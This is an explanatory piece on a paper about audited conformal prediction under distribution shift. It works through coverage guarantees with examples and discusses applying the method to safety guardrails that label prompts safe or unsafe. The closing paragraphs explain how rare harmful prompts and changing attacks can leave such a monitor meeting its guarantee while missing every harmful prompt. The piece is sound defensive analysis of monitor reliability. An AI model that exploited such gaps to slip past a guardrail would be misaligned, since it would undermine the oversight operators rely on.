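*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) combines a correctness model with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels. The method makes no assumption about how the new population differs from the old one, but it requires labelled examples from the new population, which are split into two parts.

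They use the first part to train an audit model that estimates how likely the existing classifier is to be right. With two labels, this estimate converts to label probabilities just as a correctness score does. For example, a "safe" verdict that is 95% likely to be right gives 0.95 for "safe" and 0.05 for "unsafe".

The second part determines which labels belong in the set. The simplest scoring rule gives each labelled example a score of 1 minus the probability of its true label. For a 90% guarantee with 100 examples, the cut-off is the 91st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, a new prompt's set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. The prompt above gets only "safe", so the system can act. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, both labels would enter the set and the prompt would go to review.

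The set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 90% of the time, averaged over the new population. This does not limit the error rate among automatic decisions to 10%. Suppose 80 of 100 prompts get one label and are decided automatically, and 20 get both labels. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all ten permitted errors could fall among the 80 automatic decisions, an error rate of 12.5%. This is partly why the conformal sets of Saeed and colleagues, which had no audit model, exceeded the 10% target so often.

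Another version of the method aims to give the same guarantee for inputs on which the classifier is reliable and those on which it is unreliable. The audit model has to sort them, and its mistakes weaken the guarantee. Let $h$ be the true share of a group and $q$ the share of all inputs that the audit model puts on the wrong side of the dividing line. With a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the probability that the set contains the true label for that group is at least

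$$1-\alpha-\frac{(1+\alpha)\,q}{h}$$

If 10% of inputs are unreliable and the audit model misplaces 3% of all inputs, the lower limit for the unreliable group is 0.9 − 1.1 × 0.03 / 0.10, or 57%. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees 90% for that group, though the actual figure may be much higher than 57%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and two image sets, with 10% of the inputs shifted in the main tests. In one image set, a cancer detector received some scans from another hospital. They used 200 to 2,000 labels for the images and up to 5,000 for the synthetic data. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 90% coverage on average but fell short on inputs that were difficult for the classifier. The audited versions did better on those inputs without making the prediction sets much larger overall. The audit model was less useful with very few labels, and splitting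 the data made this shortage worse.

The method has not yet been tested on guardrails, where the rarity of harmful prompts would be a serious problem. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a sample of 200 prompts contains about two harmful ones. A prediction set that always contained only "safe" would include the true label 99% of the time, meeting the 90% guarantee while missing every harmful prompt.

An operator could calibrate on harmful prompts separately, but a 99% guarantee would then need 99 of them, as with conformal risk control. Finding that many would mean labelling about 9,900 prompts from ordinary traffic, and training the audit model would take more. If the attacks then changed again, the guarantee would not cover the new ones.
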